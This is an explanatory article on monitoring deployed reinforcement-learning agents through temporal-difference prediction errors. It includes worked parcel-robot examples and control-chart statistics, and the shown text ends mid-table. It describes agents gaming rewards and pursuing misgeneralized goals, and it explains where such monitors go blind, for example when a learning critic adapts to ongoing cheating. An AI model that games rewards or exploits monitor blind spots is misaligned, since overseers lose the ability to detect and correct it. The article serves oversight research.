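# Monitoring deployed agents for goal misgeneralization through value-prediction surprise

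## What is value-prediction surprise, and what is it meant to detect?

Value-prediction surprise is a running measure of how far an AI agent's rewards differ from those a learned model predicted. It applies to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Many such programs already have a reward predictor after training, and calculating its errors takes very little computation. The proposal is to keep calculating them after deployment and to treat a run of unusual errors as a warning. The warning might mean that the agent has met conditions unlike those of its training, that it has begun to earn reward by cheating, or that it is skilfully pursuing the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. This last failure is hard to notice because an agent with the wrong goal can look as competent as one with the right goal.

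### Rewards, returns and values

Suppose a robot carries parcels through an office building. At every step the robot is in a *state*, which consists of where it is, whether it is carrying a parcel, and whether the door ahead is open. It takes an *action*, such as driving forward or calling the lift, and ends up in a new state. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. In practice it is usually a neural network that gives each action a probability. After each action the robot receives a *reward*, a number the designers use to express what they want. This robot earns 10 for handing over a parcel and 0 for everything else.

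Designers usually make later rewards count for less. They multiply a reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 that is two steps away counts as 8.1. The *return* is the discounted sum of all future rewards. The *value function*, V, gives the expected return from each state if the agent follows a given policy from then on. V is an average over chance outcomes, so the returns from single episodes will fall above and below it. V also depends on the policy, so a promising state can have a low value if the agent handles it badly.

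Nobody can write down V for a sizeable building, so training has to estimate it. Actor-critic methods, such as PPO (proximal policy optimization), train two models together. The *actor* is the policy, and the *critic* is a learned estimate of V. Training uses the critic to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than usual. The actor can run the agent alone after training, so engineers can discard the critic unless they want to use it to measure value-prediction surprise.

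### The TD error on one delivery

The raw material is the temporal-difference error, or TD error. Yahja, Kaviani and colleagues (2023), in *DeepADMR*, built a monitor for radio networks on it and write it in the standard form:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Here V(sₜ) is the critic's prediction before the step. The other two terms make up the revised prediction after it: the reward rₜ that actually came in, plus the discounted value of the state the agent has reached. A positive error means that the step went better than predicted and a negative one that it went worse. (Sign conventions vary. The formula that the same authors give for the monitor itself has the signs reversed.)

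Suppose the robot's route runs from the depot through a corridor and then a lift lobby to the recipient's door, where the handover earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode. If handovers never failed in training, an accurate critic assigns 10 to the door, 9 to the lobby, 8.1 to the corridor and 7.29 to the depot. Today somebody has propped open a fire door, which lets the robot skip the lobby. Then nobody answers at the recipient's door, and the episode ends without a reward.

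| Step | Reward | Value before | Value after | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot to corridor | 0 | 7.29 | 8.1 | 0 + 0.9 × 8.1 − 7.29 = 0 |
| Corridor straight to door | 0 | 8.1 | 10 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 8.1 = +0.9 |
| Door, nobody answers | 0 | 10 | 0 (episode over) | 0 + 0 − 10 = −10 |

All three steps gave zero reward, but their errors differ because a TD error measures departure from the prediction, regardless of how good the step was. An ordinary handover gives a reward of 10 and an error of zero. This insensitivity to the size of the reward is the main advantage over monitoring reward directly. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a traffic-control system that used moving averages of reward to detect change. An average of rewards drops whenever the robot happens to get a run of distant addresses. TD errors stay near zero through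 such a run, but only if the critic has learned that distant addresses bring reward later. The whole method depends heavily on the critic's predictions being accurate.

When discounted like rewards, the step errors add up to the episode's return minus the critic's opening prediction. In this episode, they total 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.81 × (−10) = −7.29, which equals the robot's return of 0 minus the 7.29 that the critic predicted at the depot. The values in between always cancel, however good or bad the critic is. A monitor can therefore follow the errors step by step, or wait for the end of the episode and compare the return with the opening prediction.

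A single error of −10 means little, because someone may just have gone out for lunch. Only a running statistic, such as an average or accumulated sum over many errors, can separate bad luck from a lasting change. "Value-prediction surprise" covers any statistic of that kind. The word "surprise" is borrowed from psychology, but here it implies nothing about what goes on inside the machine. Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, count 18 mathematical definitions of surprise in the literature. Their taxonomy separates "prediction surprise", a mismatch between a prediction and an observation, from "change-point detection surprise", which measures the probability that the environment has changed. A TD error is a form of prediction surprise, but the operator of a deployed agent wants to know about change. The running statistic is an attempt to detect that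 change from the TD errors.

An outcome can be improbable without teaching the observer anything. *Mutual Information Surprise* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a dartboard on which every spot is equally likely. Each throw lands somewhere improbable, so it scores as surprising under the usual information-theoretic measure, although the thrower has nothing left to learn about the board. Similarly, an agent in a noisy but completely familiar environment will keep producing large TD errors. The paper also points out that squared and absolute prediction errors, both common scores in anomaly detection, amount to that information-theoretic measure under particular assumptions about the noise. Both scores discard the sign of the error. The sign is useful to a monitor because the failures it should catch seem, at least at first sight, to push the error in different directions.

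### Three targets

*Distribution shift* is any difference between the situations an agent trained on and those it meets in use. The difference may be in what the agent observes or in how the world responds to its actions. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes out-of-distribution detection as identifying whether an environment differs from the one used in training. An agent can also cause a shift through its own actions. In the DeepMind paper *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues trained an agent on a grid where it earned reward for apples and lost reward when monsters caught it. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and was then in an environment without monsters, which it had rarely seen in training.

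A distribution shift can be harmless. For example, the building's owners might repaint the corridor without affecting the robot's deliveries.

*Goal misgeneralization* is narrower. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They define it as the case where an agent earns low reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward. This different reward is a *proxy goal*, which matched the intended goal in training but no longer does. Suppose every recipient during training had an office at the far end of the corridor. The robot may have learned to deliver to the recipient or to drive to the far end, and we can't tell which from its training record. If a recipient moves to an office halfway along, a robot with the proxy goal will drive smoothly past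 the right door to the end of the corridor.

The formal definition of goal misgeneralization has two conditions. Reward in the new environment must be low, and the agent's path must be more probable under a mixture of goal-seeking agents than under a mixture of "devices", meaning policies with no goal. Langosco and colleagues computed both probabilities in a small gridworld. A policy that reliably walked to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, as did a robust policy that found the goal wherever it was. For a policy that got stuck when its starting point moved, the probability was 0.0674. Under this definition, the misgeneralizing policy differs from the stuck one in being goal-directed, and from the robust one only in earning little of the intended reward. This is a decent argument for building a monitor out of reward predictions, but it also suggests a problem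 for any deployment in which nobody measures the intended reward.

Shah and colleagues add the requirement that the agent be capable of the intended task in the new setting. One of their examples shows why they distinguish wrong goals from plain breakdown. An agent in a simulated 3D world had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, which it could learn in training by following an expert bot. When the researchers flipped its visual input upside down, the agent got stuck and earned roughly zero reward. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot and accumulated penalties, scoring far below a random policy.

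*Reward hacking* means obtaining high measured reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the reward. Shah and colleagues call much the same thing "specification gaming". The flaw is in the reward itself. For example, if the robot's scanner credits a new delivery each time a parcel touches the recipient's desk, the robot can get another 10 by lifting the parcel and setting it down again. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) gives a definition suited to agents that are still learning: a policy update induces reward hacking if it raises the expected return under the observed reward and lowers it under the intended one. An older definition, by Skalse and colleagues, applies to the rewards themselves. As *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) summarizes it, a proxy reward is hackable if it ranks one policy strictly above another and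 the true reward ranks them strictly the other way round.

Langosco and colleagues distinguish reward misspecification from goal misgeneralization by how well the agent scores on its training reward. An agent with a misspecified reward behaves badly but scores well, while an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both can happen together, when designers specify a goal imperfectly and the system then generalizes it badly.

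So what should the TD errors do in each case? The naive answer is tidy.

| Target | Intended reward | Measured reward | Capabilities | Surprise one would expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | Any | Any | Intact or broken | Larger errors, of either sign |
| Goal misgeneralization | Low | Low, if anyone still measures it | Intact | A run of negative errors |
| Reward hacking | Low | High | Intact | A run of positive errors |

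The parcel robot's errors in three cases illustrate the naive answer. If a new carpet slows its wheels so that the corridor takes two steps instead of one, the extra step has an error of 0.9 × 8.1 − 8.1 = −0.81. If the robot drives to the far end when the recipient sits halfway along, the critic predicts 10 at the usual door but the reward is 0, so the error is −10. If the robot sets down the parcel, collects a reward of 10 and stays at the desk, where it can repeat the delivery, the error is 10 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = +9.

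The robot that pursues the wrong goal produces an error of −10 at the far door, and so did the robot whose recipient had gone to lunch. Nobody could tell the two apart from the error alone. If the error keeps coming back, the operator can rule out bad luck, but a recipient who has left the company would also cause a −10 every day, even though the robot's goal is correct. The sign and size of the surprise can at best narrow down the cause.

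### Frozen or learning, with reward or without

Whether the naive answer holds at all depends on two facts about the deployment.

How long the surprise lasts depends partly on whether the agent still learns. A *frozen agent* keeps the policy and critic it had at the end of training, so if the world changes permanently, the errors persist. A *learning agent* keeps updating both during use, and its critic adjusts to the reward the agent now receives. If the robot with the faulty scanner collects 10 at every step indefinitely, the true discounted value of standing at the desk is 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100. Once the critic has learned this, the error is 10 + 0.9 × 100 − 100 = 0, so the surprise disappears while the robot is still cheating. There is also no surprise when an agent learns a hack during training and is deployed afterwards, because its critic already predicts the reward from the hack.

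Agents that keep learning during use can misgeneralize too. In another of Shah and colleagues' environments, an agent chops trees for reward with no separation between training and use, and trees grow back more slowly the fewer there are. Early on, better chopping always earned more reward. The agent then got good enough to strip most of its environments bare, and it received almost no reward for a long time before it learned to chop sustainably. The proxy goal was "chop as fast as possible", and the agent's own growing competence caused the distribution shift.

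It also matters whether the agent or the monitor is learning, since a monitor can adapt while the agent stays fixed. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), a robot's policy stays frozen while conditions change without notice, and a separate monitor reads the policy's internal features and refits its own last layer after each episode.

Computing TD error also requires someone to measure reward during deployment, because the formula includes the reward term rₜ. In some deployments this reward is available. The agent that followed the bad guide, for example, received its past reward as an observation, so it had evidence of its mistake throughout. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, a verdict of success or failure comes only once, after the episode. In other cases the reward existed only in the training simulator, so a monitor has to use substitutes. Even when reward is available, its usefulness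 depends on the type of failure. Measuring the training reward during deployment exposes the loss from goal misgeneralization because that reward was sound. In reward hacking, the measured reward is itself flawed, so a monitor that relies on it will report good performance.

### Where the idea comes from

The temporal-difference (TD) error was originally a learning signal. In 1988, Richard Sutton described TD learning as a way to improve predictions using the difference between successive ones. In the 1990s, neuroscientists found that midbrain dopamine neurons behave much as if they signal such an error, firing according to the gap between the reward received and the reward expected. In both settings, the error drives learning and shrinks as learning proceeds.

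White (2015) made early use of value-prediction surprise as an alarm in *Developing a predictive approach to knowledge*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Alberta. He ran many small value predictors, which he called demons, on mobile robots, and wanted to detect when one of them encountered something unforeseen. His "unexpected demon error" is the absolute value of the moving average of a demon's TD errors, divided by their long-run standard deviation (plus a small constant to avoid division by zero). Errors that scatter around zero cancel in the average, and the effect of a single outlier soon fades. Errors that persist in one direction raise the measure and keep it high.

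White tried the measure on a small wheeled robot with two demons, one predicting how soon the robot would bump into something if it drove forward, the other predicting battery current if it turned on the spot. After several minutes of learning, he paused the robot and put a five-pound load on it. The battery demon's measure rose sharply, while the bump demon's hardly changed. The robot's program made it spin in place to gather data until the measure fell below 0.2, a threshold White had found by trial and error. The robot then resumed its earlier behaviour, still carrying the load. In a learning agent, surprise can fall in the same way because the predictor has adapted to a change that is still present.

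White described the result as a limited form of artificial curiosity, and Linke, Ady and colleagues (2019) later studied the wider question of how an agent should adapt its behaviour to learn many value predictions. This research treats surprise as a reason to explore, while a safety monitor would compute the same number to decide when to stop the agent or alert a person.

Yahja and colleagues come closest to the monitor discussed here. Their agents route packets through a network of moving radios, and each radio feeds the TD errors of a PPO-trained critic into a chart that accumulates persistent outliers. They trained the agents with 12 radios and no jamming, and report persistent deviations when they added a jammer and again when they enlarged the network to 50 radios. Both were tests of distribution shift with reward still measured, since each radio computes its own reward from the acknowledgements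 it receives. The jamming test was rather favourable to the monitor because the jammer sat near the sender and blocked incoming acknowledgements, which corrupted the reward signal directly. A packet could in principle arrive safely while the sender's reward fell. A monitor for goal misgeneralization can't rely on such corruption, because the agent's sensors and reward can both be working correctly.

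TD errors have also been used to measure how much a policy forgets during further training. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025), a study of drones under attack, does this by comparing the whole distribution of TD errors before and after that training.

Shah and colleagues recommend monitoring models during deployment to detect goal misgeneralization in particular, "ideally before it becomes catastrophic". They add that after detecting it, the developer must still work out how to change or retrain the model. Their recommendation does not specify which signal to monitor, and value-prediction surprise is one candidate.

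No published experiment appears to have run a TD-error monitor on an agent known to have misgeneralized its goal. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) comes closest. It tested whether an agent could avoid the failure by asking for help in unfamiliar situations, which the researchers believed no one had studied before. They used the video game CoinRun, a standard setting for the problem. The triggers for asking were based on either the agent's uncertainty about its next action or an anomaly score for its observations, and none used the critic. The action-based triggers mostly fired after the agent had already made its mistake.

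## How should the errors behave when nothing has changed, and what changes can they show?

No experiment has tested value-prediction surprise directly, so the case for it has to start from mathematics. If the critic is perfect and the world hasn't changed, TD errors follow a strict rule. Only some changes break this rule, and we can calculate in advance by how much.

### The errors of a perfect critic average zero

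Suppose the critic equals the true value function of the policy that is now running, and neither the policy nor the environment has changed. Suppose also that the state contains everything that bears on what happens next. (This last condition is the Markov property, and an environment that satisfies it is a Markov decision process.)

The return from step t is the reward at that step plus the discounted return from the next step on: Gₜ = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁. Averaging both sides over everything that can follow from state s gives the Bellman equation:

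V(s) = E[rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ = s]

Here E[… | …] means the average of the first expression given the second. Subtracting V(s) from both sides turns the expression in brackets into the TD error:

E[δₜ | sₜ = s] = 0

By the Markov property, knowing the history before s would not change this average, so the expected next error is zero whatever has happened so far. Statisticians call such a sequence a *martingale difference sequence*. A gambler's running total in a fair game is a martingale, and the wins and losses of single rounds are its differences.

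A variant of the parcel robot example shows what the rule allows. From the lift lobby, the robot goes to the front door or the back door with equal probability. The recipient always answers the front door but answers the back door only 60% of the time. A handover still earns 10, and γ is still 0.9. The front door is then worth 10, the back door 6, and the lobby 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. Leaving the lobby gives an error of 9 − 7.2 = +1.8 if the robot reaches the front door and 5.4 − 7.2 = −1.8 if it reaches the back door. At the front door the error is always 0. At the back door it is +4 with probability 0.6 and −6 otherwise, which again averages zero.

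So the errors of a perfect critic can be large, and their spread can differ from state to state. At the back door, we can even predict that the next error will probably be positive. But the errors are uncorrelated over time, because a later error averages zero whatever the earlier one was.

This means that their variances add. *Directly Estimating the Variance of the λ-Return Using Temporal-Difference Methods* (Sherstan, Bennett and colleagues, 2018) proves that the variance of the return satisfies a Bellman equation with the squared TD error in place of the reward and γ² in place of γ. From the lobby, the variance is 3.24 for the choice of door plus 0.81 × 12 for what happens after that, or 12.96. Calculating it directly gives the same result, since the return is 9 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, and 81 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 12.96.

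### The total is nothing new

Multiply the error at each step t by γᵗ and add up the results over an episode. The value terms in the sum are

−V(s₀) + γV(s₁) − γV(s₁) + γ²V(s₂) − γ²V(s₂) + …

Every value after the first appears twice with opposite signs, and the value after the end of the episode is zero. Only the rewards and the opening prediction survive:

δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + … = G₀ − V(s₀)

This telescoping identity gives the total of −7.29 for the robot's failed delivery. It holds even if the critic is inaccurate or the policy or world has changed, as long as the critic's predictions stay fixed during the episode.

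Over a full episode, then, signed surprise gives an operator no more information than comparing the return with the prediction. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) treats the TD error as the reward in a transformed version of the task where every state has a value of zero. Monitoring TD errors is then the same as monitoring reward after subtracting everything the critic expected.

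Step-by-step errors let an operator see at which step the prediction failed, without waiting for the episode to end. A single step also contains less noise than a whole return. The variance of the lobby error is 3.24, a quarter of the variance of the return from the lobby, because the lobby error doesn't include the later luck at the door.

A chart that weights every error equally will not reproduce the return exactly. For example, the failed delivery's errors of 0, +0.9 and −10 add up to −9.1 without discounting. In a long run that is not divided into episodes, the plain average of the errors approaches the average reward minus (1 − γ) times the average predicted value, so the chart still compares reward with prediction, but with different weights.

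### What a change does to the mean

Suppose the critic was exact before a change and stays frozen afterwards. If the rewards or the environment's dynamics change, the mean error in state s becomes

(new expected reward − old expected reward) + γ × (new expected V of the next state − old expected V of the next state)

V is the old critic in both places. Suppose construction now sends the robot to the back door 80% of the time. The expected value of the next state falls from 8 to 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8, so the mean error in the lobby becomes 0.9 × (6.8 − 8) = −1.08.

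The *advantage* of an action is the expected return from taking it and then following the policy as usual, minus V(s). Schulman and colleagues show that, with an exact critic, the TD error after an action is an unbiased estimate of that action's advantage. If the policy changes, the mean error is therefore the average advantage of the actions the new policy picks, measured by the old value function. Suppose the robot chooses the door itself and used to choose at random. Going to the front door has an advantage of +1.8, and going to the back door has an advantage of −1.8. If the robot now picks the back door 80% of the time, the mean error is 0.2 × 1.8 − 0.8 × 1.8 = −1.08.

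The two changes give the same number, and no statistic of the lobby errors could separate them. Separating them requires a critic that also scores actions. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, split every return into the opening prediction, the advantages of the agent's actions ("skill") and the effects of chance in the environment ("luck"). They developed the split to help agents learn from other policies' data. In a monitor, drift in the skill part would suggest a change in the policy, and drift in the rest would suggest a change in the world.

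Averaging the telescoping identity over episodes after the change gives a more general result:

expected discounted sum of errors = new expected return − old expected return, from the same starting state

Kakade and Langford published the version for changed policies in 2002 as the performance difference lemma. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) proves it the same way, by writing each advantage as an expected TD error and letting the values cancel. So average signed surprise measures how much better or worse the agent now does on the measured reward. It responds to a change in the world only as far as the change affects that reward.

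### Changes that leave no trace

Some changes don't affect the two-door robot's average return at all. Suppose the building also has a side door, where the recipient answers 80% of the time, and the critic correctly values it at 8. In one scenario, the works send the robot to the side door every time. In another, the robot still splits its visits between the front and back doors, but the recipient now answers 80% of the time at both.

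| Situation | Mean error in lobby | Mean error at door | Mean squared errors, lobby plus door | Mean return from lobby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 0 | 3.24 + 12 = 15.24 | 7.2 |
| Back door 80% of the time | −1.08 | 0 | 3.24 + 19.2 = 22.44 | 6.12 |
| Always the side door | 0 | 0 | 0 + 16 = 16 | 7.2 |
| Recipient answers 80% at both doors | 0 | −2 at front, +2 at back; 0 overall | 3.24 + 20 = 23.24 | 7.2 |

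The side-door case doesn't change the expected reward or the expected next-state value, so the mean error stays at zero in every state. The return still equals 9 in 80% of deliveries and 0 in the rest, so no statistic computed from returns could reveal the change. The spread of the step errors does reveal it, because the lobby error used to be ±1.8 and is now always zero. But an operator would have to look for unusually small errors, and most alarms are triggered only by large ones. If the robot instead switched between two front doors that were both worth 10, even the spread would stay the same.

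When the answer rates change, the mean errors are −2 at one door and +2 at the other, so they cancel in an average over all deliveries. A separate chart for each door would show both.

Blind spots of the side-door kind are common. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call two models of an environment *value equivalent*, for a given set of policies and functions, if both produce the same Bellman updates. They recommend such models to agents that plan, because a simple model can then serve as well as an accurate one. But value equivalence also means that a monitor can miss changes in the environment. By their count, the transition probabilities of an environment with 10 states and 4 actions can vary in 9 × 10 × 4 = 360 independent ways. Requiring a mean TD error of zero in each state imposes only one equation per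 state, or 10 in total, so the dynamics could still drift in 350 independent ways without changing the mean.

Their results also show that the set of equivalent models shrinks as policies and functions are added, until only the true model remains. A monitor with several critics, each predicting a different quantity, would therefore miss fewer changes than a monitor with one. With White's loaded robot, for example, only one of the two predictors registered the change.

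### New situations under old rules

In the most common picture of a distribution shift, the agent meets situations it rarely or never met in training, but the rules of the world stay the same. Li, Shi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* that changes in the reward or transition functions affect the value function, but changes in how often each state occurs do not. If the critic is exact in every state, including those that training never reached, its errors still average zero after such a shift.

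Goal misgeneralization can produce no prediction error if the value function is exact for the current policy. Suppose the robot that learned to drive to the far end of the corridor now has a recipient halfway along. The policy is frozen, and reward still comes only from a handover. An exact value function for this policy would assign zero to the start of the trip, because the robot will drive past the right door and earn nothing, so the error would be zero. The earlier error was −10 because the critic still predicted 10 at the usual door.

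So the alarm works only if the critic misgeneralizes along with the actor and overestimates value. That may well be typical, since both learned from the same episodes, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee it. The same property that prevents false alarms when the robot gets a run of distant addresses would also hide a failure that the critic had correctly predicted.

### What goes wrong with real critics

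A trained critic only approximates the true values, so its errors have a nonzero mean in some states before anything changes. If it overestimates every value by b, the mean error is −(1 − γ)b at each step that doesn't end the episode. The obvious correction is to run the final, frozen agent under known conditions, record the mean error, and measure later errors from that baseline instead of zero. This works well only if the baseline run reflects the mix of states in deployment, because otherwise a harmless change in the mix will shift the average.

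The critic may also estimate values for a policy that is no longer running. Agents usually explore during training, and engineers often turn exploration off for deployment. Suppose the robot chose the front door 90% of the time in training and the back door otherwise. An accurate critic would have valued the lobby at 0.9 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6) = 8.64. Once deployed, the robot always picks the front door, and each delivery gives an error of 9 − 8.64 = +0.36 although nothing is wrong. Refitting the critic to data from the final policy removes this bias.

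Hidden state is harder to correct. Suppose the recipient is on holiday for one full week in five, and nothing in the robot's state shows this. The critic values the door at 8. Each delivery gives an error of +2 in a normal week and −8 in a holiday week. The errors average zero in the long run, but Tuesday's −8 is predictable from Monday's, so they no longer form a martingale difference sequence. A monitor would record five large negative errors in a row, even though training included holiday weeks.

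*Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, 2024) offers a way to test for hidden state before deployment. The test compares two value estimates, one learned from one-step predictions, which assumes the Markov property, and one learned from full returns, which does not. The difference is exactly zero in every Markov decision process and almost always nonzero in a broad class of environments with hidden state. Reducing the difference during training also helped agents learn a memory that made up for the missing information. A critic with such a memory could in principle recognize the holiday after the first unanswered door.

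Some monitors may use errors that span several steps. A k-step error adds up k rewards before using the critic's prediction for the rest, and Schulman and colleagues show that it equals a discounted sum of k one-step errors. Longer errors depend less on the critic's later predictions. If the critic overestimates everything by 1 and γ is 0.99, the one-step error averages −0.01, while the 100-step error averages about −0.63. Longer errors are also noisier, and consecutive ones overlap. Two consecutive five-step errors share four of their five terms, so with similar noise at each step and γ near 1, their correlation is about 0.8. A chart that treated five-step errors as independent would count the same chance error five times.

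### Small errors do not prove an accurate critic

The best-known objection to drawing strong conclusions from these errors comes from *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022), which compares the Bellman error with the value error. The *Bellman error* is the expected TD error, with the sign reversed in the paper's convention. The *value error* is the difference between the critic's prediction and the true value. If the Bellman error is zero everywhere, so is the value error, but the paper shows that a small Bellman error implies little about the value error.

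The first critic adds 1 to every true value. The overestimates before and after each step nearly cancel, so with γ = 0.99 the Bellman error is only 0.01. The second critic adds +1 or −1 at random to each true value. Its predictions are also wrong by 1, but its average absolute Bellman error is 1. If the first critic's constant is raised from 1 to 100, the two critics have the same average absolute Bellman error, but the first is a hundred times less accurate. In general, for γ = 0.99, the average value error can lie anywhere between about half the average absolute Bellman error and 100 times it.

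The other construction involves missing data. Two states follow one another, and all rewards are zero, so both true values are too. The dataset contains only the move from the first state to the second. A critic that assigns C to the first state and C/γ to the second has zero error on this dataset, however large C is.

Both effects appeared in practice. The researchers trained value functions for expert agents in deterministic simulated locomotion tasks, so noise could not distort the comparison. On a single run of 1,000 steps in the HalfCheetah task, a method that directly minimized the Bellman error reached an average Bellman error of 0.41 and a value error of 23.39. A method that fitted the observed returns had a larger Bellman error, 2.76, but a far smaller value error, 2.75.

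Low surprise therefore does not show that a critic is accurate, and an operator cannot choose between two critics by comparing the size of their errors. But a monitor tracks *one* fixed critic over time and checks whether its errors have moved away from their own baseline, and neither construction shows that this fails.

Fujimoto and colleagues found that Bellman error and value error were correlated when they compared only value functions trained by the same method and tested them on data from the policy being evaluated. Across five tasks, the correlations were 0.74 to 0.99 for the direct method. For an iterative method, they were 0.72 to 0.81 in four tasks but 0.11 in the fifth. On data from a slightly noisier policy, all five correlations for the direct method were negative. The positive correlations are encouraging because a deployed agent generates data from its own policy. However,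 the correlations were calculated across many critics in an unchanged world, so they are only indirect evidence about one critic before and after a change.

The paper also proves that the value error equals the average *signed* Bellman error along the policy's future path, divided by 1 − γ. Signed errors therefore keep the information that absolute errors lose, but only a small part of it appears at each step. If a change lowers the true value of every state by 1, then with γ = 0.99 the mean error is only −0.01 per step, which noise can easily hide. A version of the missing-data construction can also occur in deployment. If a critic assigns steadily rising values along an unfamiliar route that leads to no reward, every error is zero until the expected reward fails to arrive.

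*Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection* (Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues, 2023) responds to the general pessimism about Bellman errors by proving that a small enough error guarantees an accurate value function if the data adequately cover every combination of state and action. A frozen agent that repeats the same few routines will seldom produce such data. The paper's other main point is that researchers had been measuring Bellman errors badly. This point is directly relevant to choosing which statistic a monitor should use.

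### Signed, absolute, squared or standardized?

Squaring the errors prevents positive and negative ones from cancelling, but it also makes noise add to the total instead of averaging out. Zitovsky and colleagues prove, for critics that score actions, that the mean squared TD error equals the mean squared Bellman error plus the average variance of the reward and next value that the critic is trying to predict. Before any change, the two-door robot's squared errors add up to 15.24 per delivery, all of it noise because the critic is exact.

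A worse critic can even have a lower squared error. *Policy Evaluation and Temporal-Difference Learning in Continuous Time and Space* (2021) gives an example in which the true value at time t and position x is x². The function that minimizes the mean squared TD error is (2t − 1)x², which equals −x² at time zero and so has the wrong sign.

Squared errors also respond weakly to small shifts. If the mean error moves from zero to m and the noise stays the same, the average square rises by m², so a shift of 0.1 adds only 0.01. Sometimes squared errors don't respond at all. When the robot starts going to the back door 80% of the time, the lobby error is still +1.8 or −1.8, so its square stays at 3.24 and its absolute value at 1.8, and only the signed average changes. The average square at the door does rise, from 12 to 19.2, but the critic is still exact there, and the rise comes from the robot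 visiting the noisier door more often.

Dividing each error by the usual spread of errors in that state solves this last problem. The method of Sherstan and colleagues can supply the spread by training a second predictor on the squared TD errors of the first. In one setting, it estimates the variance of the one-step error in each state. If the first predictor is slightly inaccurate, their variance equation is off by an amount proportional to that inaccuracy. Their experiments used small environments with a separate table entry for every state, so they don't show how well the method would work with a large neural network.

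Standardizing keeps the mean at zero when nothing has changed, because the divisor depends only on the state before the step. But the divisor is zero in a state with no noise, such as the front door, so the monitor needs a minimum divisor. The standardized errors also no longer add up to the change in return, and they give the most weight to the states where the critic is usually most precise, which may not be the states where failures do the most harm.

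| Statistic | Average with an exact critic and no change | What moves it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed error | 0 | A change in expected reward or next-state value | Opposite shifts in different states cancel |
| Absolute error | Typical size of the noise | Larger shifts, or a change in the noise | Can miss a change of sign |
| Squared error | Variance of the noise | Larger shifts, or a change in the noise | A few extreme errors can dominate it |
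| Signed error divided by its usual spread in that state | 0 | The same changes as the signed error, weighted by precision | Needs a good estimate of the spread |

The signed, standardized error seems the best default, since it has a known mean and keeps the direction of the change. A second chart on the squares of the standardized errors, with alarms for both unusually low and unusually high values, would catch the side-door change. A monitor could catch shifts that cancel across states by keeping separate averages for different parts of the environment. Zitovsky and colleagues remove the noise by training a regression model to predict the average target from the state and action. A similar model, fitted to recent deployment data, could also help find states where the TD error has become predictable. Each addition needs more data, and each extra chart adds false alarms, whether it uses a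 plain average or an accumulating sum such as CUSUM.

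## How often would an alarm be false, and how late would a true one come?

Every monitor needs an alarm threshold, and lowering it makes true alarms come sooner but false ones more frequent. Factory engineers have worked on this trade-off since Walter Shewhart introduced control charts in the 1920s, and their terms also apply to monitoring agents. A process is *in control* until something changes. The *average run length* (ARL) is the expected number of observations before an alarm. While the process is in control, any alarm is false, so the ARL is the expected time to a false alarm. The *detection delay* is the number of observations between a real change and the alarm.

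### Three charts for the same errors

All three standard charts can use the standardized TD error y, which is the TD error minus its baseline mean, divided by its baseline standard deviation. For now, we assume these values are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 when the process is in control.

The *Shewhart chart* tests each error separately and gives an alarm when y is above +3 or below −3. Gaussian noise falls outside these limits with probability 0.0027, so the in-control ARL is 1/0.0027, or about 370.

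The *EWMA chart* (exponentially weighted moving average) updates a running average z, which starts at zero:

zₜ = λyₜ + (1 − λ)zₜ₋₁

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller λ gives older observations more weight. The chart raises an alarm when z is further from zero than L√(λ/(2 − λ)), where the operator chooses L to set the ARL. White's moving average of TD errors is closely related to this chart.

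The *CUSUM chart* (cumulative sum) keeps two totals, one for errors that are too high and one for errors that are too low:

C⁺ₜ = max(0, C⁺ₜ₋₁ + yₜ − k)

C⁻ₜ = max(0, C⁻ₜ₋₁ − yₜ − k)

Subtracting the allowance k at every step keeps ordinary noise from accumulating, and the floor at zero stops a long good spell from offsetting a later bad one. The alarm goes off when either total exceeds a threshold h.

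Here are eight errors from an agent that has started to do slightly worse than its critic predicts. The settings for CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) and EWMA (λ = 0.2, L = 2.938) are common ones. They put the EWMA limits at about ±0.98.

| Step | Standardized error | EWMA | Lower CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.3 | −0.06 | 0 |
| 2 | −1.2 | −0.29 | 0.7 |
| 3 | −1.6 | −0.55 | 1.8 |
| 4 | +0.4 | −0.36 | 0.9 |
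| 5 | −1.9 | −0.67 | 2.3 |
| 6 | −1.4 | −0.81 | 3.2 |
| 7 | −1.7 | −0.99 (alarm) | 4.4 |
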